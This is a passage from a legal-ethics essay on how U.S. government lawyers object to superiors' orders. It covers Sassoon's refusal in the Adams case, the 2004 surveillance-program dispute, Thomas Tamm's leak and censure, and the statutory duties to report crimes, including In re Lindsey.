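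Bove's memorandum said he was acting with the Attorney General's authorization, so Sassoon was appealing to someone at the top of the department's ladder who had already approved the order. The appeal was still worthwhile because the Attorney General could easily cancel the order and might not have heard the objections to it.

### The reply, and the people who left

Bove replied on February 13 in his *Letter from Acting Deputy Attorney General Emil Bove III to U.S. Attorney* (2025), accepting the resignation that Sassoon had emailed that afternoon. He transferred the case to Washington and placed two of her prosecutors, Hagan Scotten and Derek Wikstrom, on paid leave. The Attorney General's office and the Office of Professional Responsibility (OPR), which investigates misconduct by the department's lawyers in their legal work, would investigate both men and evaluate Sassoon's conduct.

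Neither the letters nor the court record shows that Bondi answered Sassoon or met her. When Wadler complained about Bio-Rad's managers, the audit committee hired an outside firm to investigate. In the Adams case, Bove, whose order was in dispute, answered the complaint himself and opened investigations of the people who had made it. One of the two investigating offices was OPR, where a department lawyer might otherwise have taken an allegation of misconduct against Bove.

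Bove disputed Sassoon's complaint that the process had been rushed. He said he had reviewed the court filings and her office's internal memoranda, held three meetings and invited written submissions from both sides. He added that he was discussing leaks when he questioned the note-taking.

Five lawyers in or overseeing the Public Integrity Section, the department's unit for corruption cases, resigned on the same day, including its acting head and the official who supervised it. Scotten wrote in *Resignation Letter from Assistant United States Attorney* that, contrary to Bove's account, Sassoon had never asked him to file the motion, so he had never had the chance to refuse, though he agreed with her. She had not passed the order down, which spared the lawyers below her from having to choose whether to obey it.

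In Washington, Bove did the reverse. According to press reports in the court record, he gave the section's remaining prosecutors an hour to decide who would file the motion, and one agreed. Bove signed the motion on February 14 with two other department lawyers, neither of whom appeared at the hearing or signed anything later. Those two could probably have relied on Rule 5.2's protection for junior lawyers, because it was at least arguable that the government may drop a case for reasons like these, and the judge did eventually dismiss it.

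### The department's case and Sassoon's

Bove mainly argued that the decision belonged to the Attorney General. Federal law vests the functions of the department's other officers in the Attorney General, who had authorized the dismissal to carry out a policy of the elected President. Prosecutors have wide discretion to drop cases, and courts rarely interfere. A U.S. Attorney, he argued, sees one district and lacks information that senior officials have about national security. When President Biden decided to release Bout, Bove wrote, a prosecutor from Sassoon's own office filed the motion to carry out that decision, regardless of what anyone there thought of it. Bove concluded that Sassoon had broken her oath by substituting her judgment for that of the officials entitled to decide.

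Much of this is right. Someone has to make the final decision on whether the United States will prosecute, and Sassoon, who had been in office for three weeks, did not have that authority. If every prosecutor could continue a case that the Attorney General wanted to end, the Attorney General could not protect defendants from an overzealous one. Bove quoted a 1940 speech in which Attorney General Robert Jackson said that federal prosecutors needed some centralized control. Sassoon had cited the same speech on the prosecutor's duty to be impartial.

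But the power to end a case does not include the power to make a particular lawyer vouch for the reasons. In Miller's example of the parochial schools, the department lawyer can honestly present legal arguments she finds unconvincing, because everyone in court understands that they are arguments. The motion to dismiss Adams's case also had to tell the judge why the government was dropping it. If Sassoon believed that one reason was a pretext and the other a bargain, she could not sign the motion without misleading the judge. The department could find another lawyer, as it did, and keep its authority over the case.

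Both sides also claimed to serve the same client. Sassoon quoted the Supreme Court's description of a federal prosecutor as the representative of a sovereign that must govern impartially. A week before Sassoon wrote to her, Bondi had issued the U.S. Department of Justice's *General Policy Regarding Zealous Advocacy on Behalf of the United States* (2025), which provides that the President sets the interests of the United States. This resembles OLC's 1982 position that the Executive states the client's wishes. Under the policy, a prosecutor has nobody to appeal to on the client's behalf once the President's appointees have decided.

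Bove also objected to what he described as Sassoon's suggestion that the President pardon Adams. He thought she wanted to avoid an unpleasant duty. However, a pardon would not have needed a judge's permission or a prosecutor's signature, and the President would have been openly responsible for it. It would also have removed the threat of new charges.

### What a prosecutor can tell a judge

Sassoon based her refusal on Rule 3.3, which requires candor to the tribunal. New York's version resembles the Model Rule. Under the Model Rule, a lawyer may not knowingly make a false statement of fact or law to a court, fail to correct a false statement of material fact or law that the lawyer made to it, or offer evidence the lawyer knows is false. A lawyer who learns that someone has engaged in criminal or fraudulent conduct related to the proceeding must take reasonable remedial measures, including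 telling the judge if necessary. These duties override confidentiality under the Model Rules, but the override is less clear under the District of Columbia's rules.

The rule bore directly on Bove's first reason. On January 22 Sassoon's office had told Ho that Williams "did not cause Adams to be investigated" and that career officers had found the evidence. A motion based on the appearance that Williams had tainted the case would have been hard to reconcile with that statement. Sassoon's more general point, that she had no good-faith argument to offer, fits better under Rule 3.1, which forbids frivolous arguments.

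Rule 3.3 did not give her a way to take the order itself to Ho, because she had made no false statement that needed correcting, and an instruction she had refused to carry out had not yet misled anyone. A lawyer in her position can decline to sign and can withdraw from the case. Rule 1.16 requires her to withdraw if continuing would violate the ethics rules or other law, and permits it if she fundamentally disagrees with what the client insists on doing. Once a case is in court, she often needs the judge's permission to leave, and the judge can order her to stay. When she asks, she may reveal only the client information that Rule 3.3 requires or Rule 1.6 permits, so lawyers often say only that professional considerations require them to withdraw.

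Even a withdrawal without explanation can alert a judge. In July 2019 Judge Jesse Furman, of the same court, refused to let most of a Justice Department team leave a lawsuit about adding a citizenship question to the census, because the department had given no reasons for the change. In the Adams case, the department notified Ho on February 14, 2025, that four prosecutors were withdrawing, and filed the motion to dismiss the same day. By then newspapers had reported why the prosecutors were leaving.

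A government lawyer also cannot ordinarily sue to stop conduct she objects to. Section 516 of Title 28 reserves litigation involving the United States or its agencies to Justice Department officers under the Attorney General's direction, unless another law provides otherwise. Section 519 puts the Attorney General in charge of that litigation and of the U.S. attorneys. If Sassoon had filed a brief on behalf of the United States opposing the dismissal, she would have been acting under Bondi's authority, and Bondi could have withdrawn the brief the same day.

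The agency lawyer whose administrator is withholding grants is in no better position. She cannot sue him in the agency's name without the Justice Department, which would normally defend him. To sue in her own name, she would have to show that his decision injured her personally, and disagreeing with it is not ordinarily an injury. The people owed the grants could sue, and only then would a judge hear from a government lawyer, whose job would be to defend the administrator.

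### What the judge could ask

Under Rule 48(a) of the Federal Rules of Criminal Procedure, the government may dismiss an indictment only "with leave of court." Prosecutors could once drop charges as they pleased. The committee that drafted the federal rules in the 1940s proposed only that they state their reasons. The Supreme Court instead required a judge's permission and did not publicly explain why.

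Courts have since disagreed about what the requirement is for. In 1977 the Supreme Court said its main purpose was apparently to protect defendants from prosecutors who charge, dismiss and charge again. Thomas Frampton, a law professor whose article Ho cites, argues from the drafting history that the Court that adopted the rule was more worried about dubious dismissals that favored powerful defendants. That would mean the rule was written for cases like Adams's. Under the better-established reading, a judge has little to do when the defendant welcomes the dismissal.

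Judges agree that they may insist on knowing the government's actual reasons. Ho called a hearing on February 19 and questioned both sides. Adams swore that nobody had promised him anything or threatened him to get his consent. Bove told the judge that there had been no quid pro quo, and that the motion would have been valid even if there had been one. He also accepted that the department's reasoning could apply to any official with immigration responsibilities, from a police commissioner to the governor of a border state.

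Because the prosecution and the defense both wanted the case dismissed, neither would argue against dismissal. On February 21, Judge Ho appointed Paul Clement, a former Solicitor General, to file a brief on the dismissal as a friend of the court. Clement recommended dismissing the case permanently. He wrote that the prospect of new charges could make a public official appear to be serving the federal government instead of his constituents.

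Former federal judges and others put Sassoon's letter before Judge Ho by attaching it to their own briefs. Ho did not decide whether he was allowed to consider it. He first reached his conclusion from the parties' papers alone, then showed that the letter and other documents supported it too. Adams argued that publishing the letter was prosecutorial misconduct because it revealed that prosecutors were planning further charges against him.

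The department also submitted messages and drafts from Sassoon's office to show what it called "troubling conduct" there, and Ho ordered it to file them publicly. The Associated Press (2025) reported that a draft of Sassoon's letter included frank details and expressions of frustration that she removed from the final version. Ho read the messages and drafts and found no improper motive or ethical violation in them. The client controls the confidentiality of its lawyers' work, so an objecting lawyer has to assume that her superiors may publish her drafts.

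### The ruling of April 2, 2025

Ho dismissed the indictment with prejudice, so the government can never bring those charges again. He first took the department's two reasons for dismissal at face value. If impropriety had tainted the case, only a permanent dismissal would remove the taint. If the case interfered with Adams's work as mayor, the threat of reviving it would make him depend on the administration's goodwill. The department's only argument for keeping the ability to bring the charges again was that dismissal without prejudice is the default.

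Ho then examined whether the reasons were true. He found no evidence of impropriety by the prosecutors and concluded that the first reason was a pretext. The record also did not show that the case had hampered Adams on immigration. Three days after Bove's order, while still under indictment, Adams announced that he would let immigration agents operate at Rikers Island, apparently contrary to city law. The next day the President's "border czar" said on television that if Adams didn't come through, he would be in the mayor's office asking, "Where the hell is the agreement we came to?" Adams denied making any trade.

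"Everything here smacks of a bargain," Ho wrote, but he did not find that there had been an explicit one. The department had argued that even an explicit bargain would be lawful, since politicians constantly trade one public act for another and courts do not treat this as bribery. Ho replied that he knew of no case extending that principle to decisions about whom to prosecute. His view is better, because an official who can trade his votes or orders for immunity is no longer exercising his own judgment for the people who elected him.

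Ho still did not deny the motion to dismiss, because denying it would have achieved nothing. A judge cannot order the Justice Department to prosecute, and Ho knew of no authority to appoint his own prosecutor except to pursue contempt of court. If he denied the motion, the department would let the case sit until the Speedy Trial Act's seventy-day limit ran out, and he would then have to dismiss it. That had already happened in his court, where a judge in 1977 refused on public-interest grounds to dismiss charges. The government declined to pursue them, and about a year later the judge reluctantly let the defendant go.

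Ho contrasted this with a single prosecutor who drops a case for a bribe. In that situation, a judge can refuse the dismissal, and the department can assign an honest prosecutor. Courts are therefore most useful against wrongdoing that a lawyer could probably also have stopped by reporting up. When the department's leaders have made the decision, reporting up is hopeless and the judge's power is weakest. The judge can still reduce the harm and make them state their reasons in public.

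Bove had been right that a court would not keep the prosecution going. For Sassoon, who believed Adams was guilty and wanted to try him, the result was in one respect worse than the dismissal she had resisted, because the ruling prevented any later administration from reviving the charges, as Bove's plan would have allowed. Adams could still be prosecuted only for conduct outside the indictment, such as the alleged obstruction. But the judge had accepted her main criticisms of the department's reasons and had ended the leverage over Adams that she thought dangerous.

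Other judges have since used the same power in less prominent cases. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia permanently dismissed a charge against a man named Beidleman, saying that it would abdicate its responsibility if it simply approved the government's request. In *United States of America v. Nasra Ahmed* (2026), a Minnesota court did the same for a woman accused of assaulting immigration officers, to protect her from prosecutorial harassment. In *United States v. Thompson*, Howell (2026) described a motion to dismiss without prejudice as an attempt to get around the Speedy Trial Act. In all three cases, the judge was concerned with fairness to the defendant. These cases are much less useful to a prosecutor who thinks her superiors are being too lenient with a defendant.

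She might get more if the defendant had already been convicted, since a judge could then pass sentence without anything further from prosecutors. Ho left that question open, but the situation has since arisen. According to the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, the government asked an appeals court in April 2026 to vacate the convictions of four men over the January 6, 2021 attack on the Capitol, so that the trial court could consider dismissing their case.

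### The memorandum on zealous advocacy

Bondi issued the memorandum on February 5, 2025, the day she took office. It threatens discipline, and possibly dismissal, for lawyers who, because of their "personal political views or judgments," decline to sign a brief or appear in court, refuse to make good-faith arguments for the administration, or otherwise hold up the department's work. According to Lawfare, this ended a widespread practice of letting the department's lawyers decline to sign briefs or appear in court on personal moral grounds.

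There is a reasonable case for the policy. A President's policies are entitled to a defense in court, and they may not get one if the administration's lawyers decline cases they dislike. *Do or Be Dismissed* (Pierga, 2026) quotes Sean Coffey, who held Mora's old post as the Navy's general counsel under President Biden. Coffey thought it perfectly appropriate to tell lawyers to set their personal interests aside, but unusual to add that they could be fired if they didn't. In Bloomberg Government's *Bondi's Attorney Advocacy Memo Raises Independence Concerns* (2025), former Justice Department employees and other experts said the policy damaged the department's independence.

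Read literally, the memorandum does not apply to a lawyer like Sassoon. It requires only good-faith arguments and allows punishment only for refusals based on personal or political views, and she maintained that no good-faith argument existed. She cited the memorandum in her support, and Bove quoted it against her the next day. Under the ethics rules, each lawyer is answerable for what she files, but under the memorandum, her superiors decide whether she refused for legal or political reasons. Under a footnote, the memorandum creates no rights that anyone can enforce against the government, so a lawyer who loses her job cannot rely on the words "good-faith" to get it back.

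Government lawyers can also lose their jobs for telling a court the truth. In April 2025 the Justice Department fired Erez Reuveni, an immigration lawyer who later became a whistleblower, after he conceded to a judge that the government had deported a man by mistake. Liz Oyer, the department's pardon attorney, says she was fired hours after declining to recommend restoring the actor Mel Gibson's gun rights. She has sued, but the court in such a case decides whether the government could dismiss the lawyer in that way, and may never review the decision the lawyer objected to.

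By July 2025, Pierga reports, 69 of the roughly 110 lawyers in the Federal Programs Branch, which defends the administration's policies in court, had left voluntarily. That count does not measure the memorandum's effect, because the department's priorities had also changed and people leave after any election. The number of departures across the whole department was unclear when she wrote. The cause is clearer in the Adams case, where seven lawyers had resigned within two days of Sassoon's letter. By March 7 the department had reportedly put the last two members of the trial team on leave.

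By resigning, those lawyers kept their names off the motion, but they could no longer report up the ladder because they no longer had supervisors in the department. They still had a duty to keep the client's confidences. Further action was largely left to others. Senate Judiciary Committee Democrats (2025) wrote to the department's inspector general on the day of the motion. CfA, an advocacy group, filed a complaint in New York asking whether Bove's own statements to Ho had violated Rule 3.3. The department's proposed regulation on state bars would narrow this route.

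## The 2004 surveillance dispute: some lawyers went to the President, one to the press

Sassoon appealed to an Attorney General who had already approved the order she objected to. In March 2004 the Justice Department's leaders objected to a secret surveillance program that they thought was partly unlawful. The President, the only person above them, had authorized it. He changed the program after several of them prepared to resign. At about the same time Thomas Tamm, a department lawyer who knew much less about the program, telephoned a reporter. He spent about a decade under investigation for the call.

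The main public account of the leaders' dispute is the Offices of Inspectors General's *Unclassified Report on the President's Surveillance Program* (2009). Congress had ordered the inspectors general of five agencies to review the program. They interviewed about 200 people and read officials' notes from the time. Attorney General John Ashcroft and four other important witnesses declined to talk to them or did not reply, so the White House's side comes mostly from Alberto Gonzales, who was White House Counsel in 2004. The full report was classified, but according to the Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General, a partly declassified version came out after The New York Times sued for it.

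### One lawyer's approval

After the attacks of September 11, 2001, President George W. Bush authorized the National Security Agency (NSA) to intercept certain international communications without a warrant if it had reason to think one party belonged to al Qaeda or an affiliated group. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 (FISA) generally requires the government to get a warrant from a special court for such surveillance. Bush's orders also covered other intelligence activities, whose details were still secret in 2009.

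The President renewed the authorization about every 45 days, and each time the Attorney General certified it "as to form and legality." No law required the certification. Gonzales told the investigators that the certification reassured the NSA, which was doing something it had never done before, and the private companies cooperating with the agency. He also thought it would be politically useful if Congress or an inspector general reviewed the program.

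Bush decided which officials outside the operation could know about it. Apart from the FBI, only three people at the Justice Department knew before 2003: Ashcroft; James Baker, who ran the office that applied to the special court for warrants; and John Yoo, who wrote the opinions supporting the program for OLC. Yoo's supervisor, the head of OLC, did not know. Ashcroft certified the first authorization on the day he learned of the program. He later asked the White House to let his deputy and chief of staff know about it, without success.

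Yoo concluded that FISA could not restrict the President's power to conduct warrantless searches for national security. The act permits surveillance without a warrant for fifteen days after Congress declares war, which suggests that Congress meant it to apply in wartime, but Yoo did not discuss that section. He also left out *Youngstown*, the Supreme Court's leading case on how far a President can act against the will of Congress, and he described some of the activities inaccurately. OLC lawyers normally review one another's opinions, but nobody else in the office was allowed to know about this program. The Justice Department's inspector general called the reliance on a single lawyer "extraordinary and inappropriate."

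### The department refuses to certify

Yoo left in May 2003. Patrick Philbin, who took over his role, persuaded David Addington, the Vice President's counsel, to give Jack Goldsmith access to the program when Goldsmith became head of OLC in October. Philbin and Goldsmith came to doubt Yoo's reasoning. They advised Ashcroft to keep certifying the program while they prepared a new analysis. In December they warned Gonzales and Addington that the program might not survive in its current form, and the White House officials said they would "agree to pull the plug" if the problems proved serious enough.

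Goldsmith and Philbin now argued that Congress, by authorizing force against those responsible for the September 11 attacks, had exempted some of the surveillance from FISA. They thought this argument could not support some of the other activities. At Goldsmith's request, the White House gave James Comey, the new Deputy Attorney General, access to the program in January 2004. Comey explained the problem to Ashcroft on March 4, and Ashcroft agreed with him. Later that day Ashcroft went into the hospital with severe pancreatitis, which left Comey as acting Attorney General. The program's authorization was due to expire on March 11.

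Gonzales asked Goldsmith to confirm in a letter that Yoo's opinions covered the program. Goldsmith, Philbin and Comey reread the opinions and concluded that they did not cover all of the program. Gonzales then proposed a thirty-day extension, which Goldsmith refused to recommend. On March 9 Vice President Dick Cheney warned Comey that he would be risking "thousands" of lives. Comey answered that he could not support some of the activities unless the White House modified them.

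The next afternoon the White House briefed eight congressional leaders and invited nobody from the Justice Department. Gonzales said the leaders agreed the program should continue, but three of them later disputed this. That evening Bush sent Gonzales and White House chief of staff Andrew Card to Ashcroft's hospital room with a new authorization. Comey, Goldsmith and Philbin got there first. According to Comey's testimony to the Senate, Ashcroft described his legal concerns from his bed, then said they didn't matter because he was not the Attorney General, and pointed to Comey. Gonzales and Card left after about five minutes. Card later told FBI Director Robert Mueller that he and Gonzales had not known Comey was acting Attorney General, although a memorandum Goldsmith wrote on the subject five days before the visit listed Gonzales as a recipient.

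Bush signed the authorization on the morning of March 11 with Gonzales's certification in place of the Attorney General's. In the new text, he asserted that his power as commander in chief displaced any contrary law, including FISA.

Comey and Goldsmith drafted resignation letters. Ashcroft's chief of staff urged Comey to wait until Ashcroft was well enough to resign with him. At about 1:30 a.m. on March 12, Mueller wrote a letter by hand withdrawing the FBI from the program. He added that he would have to resign if the President ordered the FBI to continue without further legal advice from the Attorney General.

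Bush met Comey and then Mueller that morning. Comey thought from Bush's response that the President's staff had not fully informed him of the department's objections, though the staff had known of them for weeks. Bush said he needed only until May 6 and would shut the program down if Congress had not changed FISA by then. Mueller told Bush he was considering resigning. Bush sent Mueller to settle the legal problems with Comey and the others involved. On March 17, Bush modified some of the activities and ended others that the department thought had no legal basis.

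### What gave the objection force

The missing signature alone did not stop Bush, but Gonzales's signature was not a full substitute in practice. FISA makes unauthorized surveillance a crime, so the NSA's employees and the cooperating companies had good reason to want approval from the official in charge of federal prosecutions.

Rank also gave Comey and Mueller access to the President. They were already in the Oval Office on March 12 for the daily briefing on terrorist threats, so Comey could speak to him without asking for an appointment. As Simon points out, a lawyer's ladder ends at the highest officer she can reach, and this explains much of the difference between Comey and nearly every other government lawyer.

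Mueller could also withhold the FBI's participation, since the bureau investigated leads from the program. In the investigators' account, Mueller, but not Comey, told the President that he might resign. The person who did most to change Bush's mind may therefore have been speaking as the head of an agency and not as the department's lawyer, although Mueller's position depended on the lawyers' refusal to call the program legal.

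Their success was narrower than accounts of the hospital visit suggest. Warrantless interception of international communications continued, and in May 2004 Goldsmith and Philbin finished a 108-page opinion defending the modified program, mostly on the ground that Congress had authorized force against al Qaeda. The White House also never conceded the legal argument. On March 16, one day before the changes, Gonzales wrote to Comey that the President had "addressed definitively" how the executive branch should interpret the law.

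### Threatening to resign

A lawyer who tells her superiors that she will resign is still reporting up. She reveals nothing outside the client, and she needs nobody's permission. The threat gives them a reason to listen even if her argument has not persuaded them, because her departure would be a loss to them and might prompt questions from Congress or the press.

The threat to resign worked again in January 2021, when President Trump was considering making Jeffrey Clark, a Justice Department official, the acting Attorney General so that Clark could investigate the 2020 election. According to the D.C. Board on Professional Responsibility's *Report and Recommendation of the Board on Professional Responsibility* (2025), others at a meeting told the President that the department's leaders, the White House Counsel and other lawyers would resign together. He decided that the appointment was not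 worth "the breakage."

In the Adams case, several lawyers resigned and the dismissal went ahead. The department's leaders had ordered it, so the resignations did not threaten to leave the department without leadership, and Bove needed only one lawyer willing to file the motion. In 2004 and 2021, officials threatened to resign, and the President could still keep them by changing his mind. Bove had nothing to gain by changing his mind once newspapers had reported the resignations.

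A President's supporters can fairly object that resignation threats give unelected lawyers power over an elected official's policy, and that a threat works as well for a bad legal argument as for a good one. Having to persuade colleagues to join is some protection, because a lawyer with an eccentric theory will probably have to resign alone. But colleagues may also refuse because they need their salaries, so a lawyer's isolation is weak evidence that she is wrong.

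### The President as the highest authority

If a federal lawyer's client is the executive branch, the President is the natural choice for its highest authority. The Constitution gives him the executive power and the duty to see that the laws are faithfully executed. By statute, the Attorney General advises him on the law, and a client may reject advice. Unlike his lawyers, he is also accountable to voters. Gonzales relied on this view when he told Goldsmith on March 11 that the President had interpreted the law and that the Justice Department should not contradict him.

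Goldsmith accepted much of it. On March 12 Comey decided not to order the FBI to stop cooperating with the NSA. Goldsmith wrote in a one-page memorandum that the President had determined that the program was lawful, and that this bound the whole executive branch, including Comey when he exercised the Attorney General's powers. Goldsmith thought part of the program had no legal support, but he thought the President could overrule him. Executive Order 14215 now applies much the same principle to every employee of the executive branch.

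According to his notes, Mueller told Bush that as FBI director he had an "independent obligation" to make sure the bureau acted legally, and that a presidential order alone did not make its actions legal.

Mueller and Goldsmith can both be right, because final authority within the executive branch does not make a decision lawful. Rule 1.13 covers cases in which an organization's highest authority insists on a clear violation of law. On this reading, a lawyer may not countermand the President but must refuse to help him break the law. Comey came close to this position when he prepared to resign but did not interfere with the FBI's participation.

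One objection is that the ladder then ends with the person who gave the order. Bio-Rad's audit committee could hire investigators to examine the chief executive's conduct, but no body inside the executive branch has that power over the President. Geoffrey Miller answers that Congress and the courts can protect themselves, but they can do so only if they know what is happening. Until 2006 the presiding judge was the only member of the special court who knew of the program. The White House chose which members of Congress to brief and left the department's lawyers out of the March 10 meeting, when their objections mattered most.

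Even so, it can be worth appealing to a President who gave the order. If Comey read him correctly, Bush did not fully understand the objections until March 12, and he changed the program within five days. Appealing to a President who knows that he is breaking the law and intends to continue would achieve nothing, and his lawyers could only refuse, resign or look for a lawful way to tell someone outside the executive branch.

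### What Tamm tried first

Tamm joined Baker's office, the Office of Intelligence Policy and Review, in 2003. He later told his story to Isikoff (2008) for the Newsweek article *The Fed Who Blew the Whistle*. He had noticed that only the Attorney General could sign certain wiretap applications, which went only to the special court's chief judge. People in the office said these cases involved "the program," which Tamm did not have access to.

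Tamm asked a senior lawyer who reviewed his work what the program was. According to him, she told him not to go there and said she assumed it was illegal. A few weeks later, the office's deputy head told him that the chief judge had raised objections and that the Attorney General might be indicted. The Justice Department declined to comment on his account. Tamm then spoke to a former colleague who worked for the Senate Judiciary Committee, and she urged him to drop the subject. In the spring of 2004, after transferring to another office, he called Eric Lichtblau of The New York Times from a pay phone in a subway station.

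Tamm said he gave no operational details because he knew none. He also admitted that he was angry about the administration's policies on interrogation and the death penalty and had hoped the story would appear before the 2004 election. The Times published it in December 2005, citing nearly a dozen sources. Lichtblau has never confirmed that Tamm was one of them.

The Justice Department opened a criminal investigation two weeks after the article appeared. By the time Tamm resigned in late 2006, he was depressed and his superiors had accused him of mishandling a drug case. In August 2007 eighteen FBI agents searched his house and questioned his family. He refused to plead guilty to a felony. The department decided in 2010 not to prosecute him, but the public did not learn this until 2011. Attorney General Eric Holder gave a Senate committee no specific reasons but denied any double standard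 (Ramonas, *Holder*, 2011). An FBI agent had earlier told one of Tamm's friends that jurors might refuse to convict a "do-gooder."

### *In re Tamm*

The District of Columbia's disciplinary counsel, who prosecutes misconduct by members of its bar, opened a case against Tamm in 2009 after reading about him in the news and brought charges in December 2015. According to The Intercept's *Almost 12 Years After Calling a Reporter, DOJ Whistleblower Slapped* (2016), one charge was that he had given a client's secrets to a newspaper. The other was that he had failed to refer evidence of wrongdoing in the department to higher authority, wording that closely follows Rule 1.13.

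emptywheel's *Silencing Whistleblowers, 12 Years Later* (2016), a critical blog post, objects that the charging document describes the people Tamm consulted as his "colleagues" although two of them were his superiors. Boghani (2016), in *Whistleblower Facing Ethics Charges Over NSA Leak*, points out that Ashcroft, to whom he was supposed to report, had already approved the program. The charge had another weakness. Tamm may not have had the knowledge that triggers the duty to report up, since he had only his suspicions and what his superiors had assumed. But this also weakens the case for his call to the Times, since he disclosed a program that he did not know to be illegal.

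The charge of failing to report up never reached a decision. Tamm agreed to a public censure for breaking Rule 1.6, the confidentiality rule, and the court approved the agreement in the D.C. Court of Appeals' *In re Thomas M. Tamm* (2016). It listed five mitigating circumstances:

- he had cooperated with disciplinary counsel;
- his only aim was to make the government comply with the law;
- he had disclosed little;
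- nobody had paid him;
- the investigation had been stressful and expensive.

The censure let Tamm keep his license and his job as a public defender in Maryland. For comparison, the judges cited two lawyers who had revealed clients' secrets in motions to withdraw from cases. One had received a public censure and the other an informal admonition. Judged against those cases, leaking a classified surveillance program was a fairly ordinary breach of confidence. Most of Tamm's punishment came from the criminal investigation.

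The opinion is non-precedential and rests on an agreement rather than a contested hearing. The judges did not decide whether some other law had authorized Tamm's disclosure, or whether he should have gone to Ashcroft first. The committee of three lawyers that recommended the censure counted in his favor that he had spoken to a supervisor and thought it futile to contact the Attorney General, according to the ABA Journal's *Censure recommended for lawyer who leaked info on warrantless wiretap program*. The committee also called the violation "very serious" and noted that Tamm "now realizes there were other options," according to The New York Times' *Whistle-Blower on N.S.A. Wiretapping Is Set to Keep Law License* (2016).

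A lawyer who discloses confidences to law enforcement rather than a newspaper may still violate confidentiality rules. In the D.C. Court of Appeals case *In re M. Adriana Koeck, a/k/a Adriana Sanford* (2018), the disciplinary board had found that a lawyer violated Rule 1.6 by giving a former employer's confidences to a reporter, and again by disclosing confidences to the United States Attorney.

### Access to the program and access to the President

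The most important difference between Tamm and Comey was what each was allowed to know. Comey could point to particular activities and explain why no statute supported them, while Tamm could say only that the program "didn't smell right." Tamm's superiors could not lawfully tell him enough to confirm or dispel his suspicion. Even Comey and Goldsmith could object only after the White House gave them access, so a President who decides who may know about a program also decides who can report it.

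Tamm overlooked at least one promising person to report to, Baker, who headed his office. Isikoff reports that Baker discovered in 2001 that information from the program was getting into warrant applications. Baker raised concerns, which led Ashcroft and the NSA's director to brief the chief judge. Comey later named Baker among the officials he believed were ready to resign in March 2004. emptywheel is more critical, saying that Baker laundered applications that the chief judge found unacceptable. Tamm did not know about the revolt among the department's senior officials, and he could not have known that Ashcroft, whom he thought it futile to approach, had come to share some of the same doubts.

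Reporting up would probably still have disappointed him. By May 2004 OLC had concluded that the remaining surveillance was lawful, so Baker or Ashcroft could at best have told him that the department had dealt with the matter. The Times exposed the part of the program that had survived the March dispute.

The effect of the leak is hard to measure. After the article, Congress debated warrantless surveillance at length, and in 2008 it passed a law that authorized much of it under new rules. Bush's last authorization expired in February 2007, after the special court began issuing orders for the surveillance. But the White House said it had worked on the move to court orders for two years, which would mean the work began before the Times published the article.

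Tamm's critics thought he should have used the official channels for whistleblowers. Frances Townsend, who once ran the office where he worked and later advised Bush on counterterrorism, told Isikoff that "there are legal processes in place" and that running to the press was dangerous. But the Ridenhour Prizes wrote in Tamm's award citation, *Truth-Telling Prize Recipient, 2009*, that there was "not a single authorized avenue" that protected a national security whistleblower who accused the executive branch of breaking the law. Both claims can be true, because Congress can create a procedure for receiving complaints without protecting the employees who use it.

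## Crimes and inspectors general: the routes Congress wrote

Frances Townsend said that Tamm should have used the legal processes in place, meaning channels open to every federal employee. The statutes that create these channels specify who receives reports, which the ethics rules do not. Suspected crimes by officials go to the Attorney General, and an inspector general can receive complaints about almost any kind of wrongdoing. Lawyers have the same access as other employees, but they must also consider whether their duty of confidentiality allows them to use it.

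### Reporting crimes to the Attorney General

Section 535(b) of Title 28 of the U.S. Code requires executive departments and agencies to promptly report to the Attorney General any information or allegation that reaches them about federal crimes "involving Government officers and employees." The report must come from the head of the agency or the person who witnessed, discovered or received the information, "as appropriate." No report is required if another law specifically assigns the investigation to someone else, or if the Attorney General has exempted that class of information.

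This duty is broader than the one in Rule 1.13 in most respects. An allegation triggers it, even if the lawyer lacks actual knowledge, and she doesn't need to show likely injury to her client or any connection with her own work. But it covers only crimes. An administrator who withholds grants because he dislikes the program may be defying a spending statute that carries no criminal penalty. If he demands a personal favor before releasing the money, he may be committing bribery or extortion, and the lawyer then has a named official outside the agency to report to.

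Until 2002 only the agency head had to report, and only violations of title 18, the main federal criminal code. Congress then extended the duty to all federal crimes and to the employees who learn of them. The change matters most when the agency head is the suspect. The words "as appropriate" do not make clear when an employee may let her agency head make the report, but it can hardly be appropriate when the agency head is the one accused.

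Some agencies have more detailed procedures. A memorandum published by CDT, a digital-rights group, describes a 1995 agreement under which intelligence agencies report possible crimes by their employees to the head of the Justice Department's Criminal Division or a designated deputy.

The Model Rules allow a lawyer to reveal confidences when other law requires it, and the District of Columbia has a similar exception. If section 535(b) requires a lawyer to report what her client tells her, she can do so without breaking the ethics rules. The section does not mention lawyers, and the leading case on how it affects them concerned a White House lawyer whom the section probably did not cover.

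### *In re Lindsey*

In January 1998, judges authorized Independent Counsel Kenneth Starr, who was already investigating President Bill Clinton's finances in Arkansas, to also investigate whether Monica Lewinsky or others had lied or obstructed justice in Paula Jones's lawsuit against Clinton. A grand jury subpoenaed Bruce Lindsey, who was both Deputy White House Counsel and an assistant to the President. Lindsey appeared three times in February and March and refused to answer some questions. He claimed executive privilege, which protects a President's discussions with advisers, and attorney-client privilege.

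The trial judge ordered him to testify, and the Office of the President appealed only on attorney-client privilege. That privilege lets a client prevent a lawyer from testifying about legal advice. It is narrower than a lawyer's ethical duty of confidentiality, which also covers what the lawyer discloses voluntarily.

The D.C. Circuit's *In re: Bruce Lindsey* (1998) held that a government lawyer may not use the government's attorney-client privilege to withhold information about possible federal crimes from a federal grand jury. The privilege still protects the government's legal advice in other settings, such as civil lawsuits and Freedom of Information Act requests.

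The majority reasoned that defending clients against criminal charges is a job for private lawyers, not government lawyers. A government lawyer swears an oath to the Constitution and works for a branch whose head must see that the laws are faithfully executed, so the lawyer's loyalties "cannot and must not lie solely with his or her client agency." The judges expected officials to keep seeking advice, since their conversations would remain confidential unless those conversations revealed possible crimes. An official who wanted complete secrecy could hire a private lawyer, as Clinton had.

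The judges also compared the privilege with executive privilege. If a prosecutor shows enough need, a President's conversations with the Vice President can become evidence in a criminal case. They thought only "a certain conceit" among lawyers could explain why a conversation with the most junior White House lawyer should get more protection than that.

The court treated section 535(b) as evidence of a strong congressional policy that executive branch employees must report crimes. It did not rest its decision on the section, because the Office of the President is neither a "department" nor an "agency" as federal law defines those words, but it found that White House lawyers had followed the policy anyway. Lloyd Cutler, a former White House Counsel, said in a 1980 speech that a White House lawyer who heard of an allegation had to warn the person he was questioning that "anything you tell me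 I'll have to report to the Attorney General." Robert Bork, Nixon's Solicitor General, gave a similar reason for declining to join the President's defense team.

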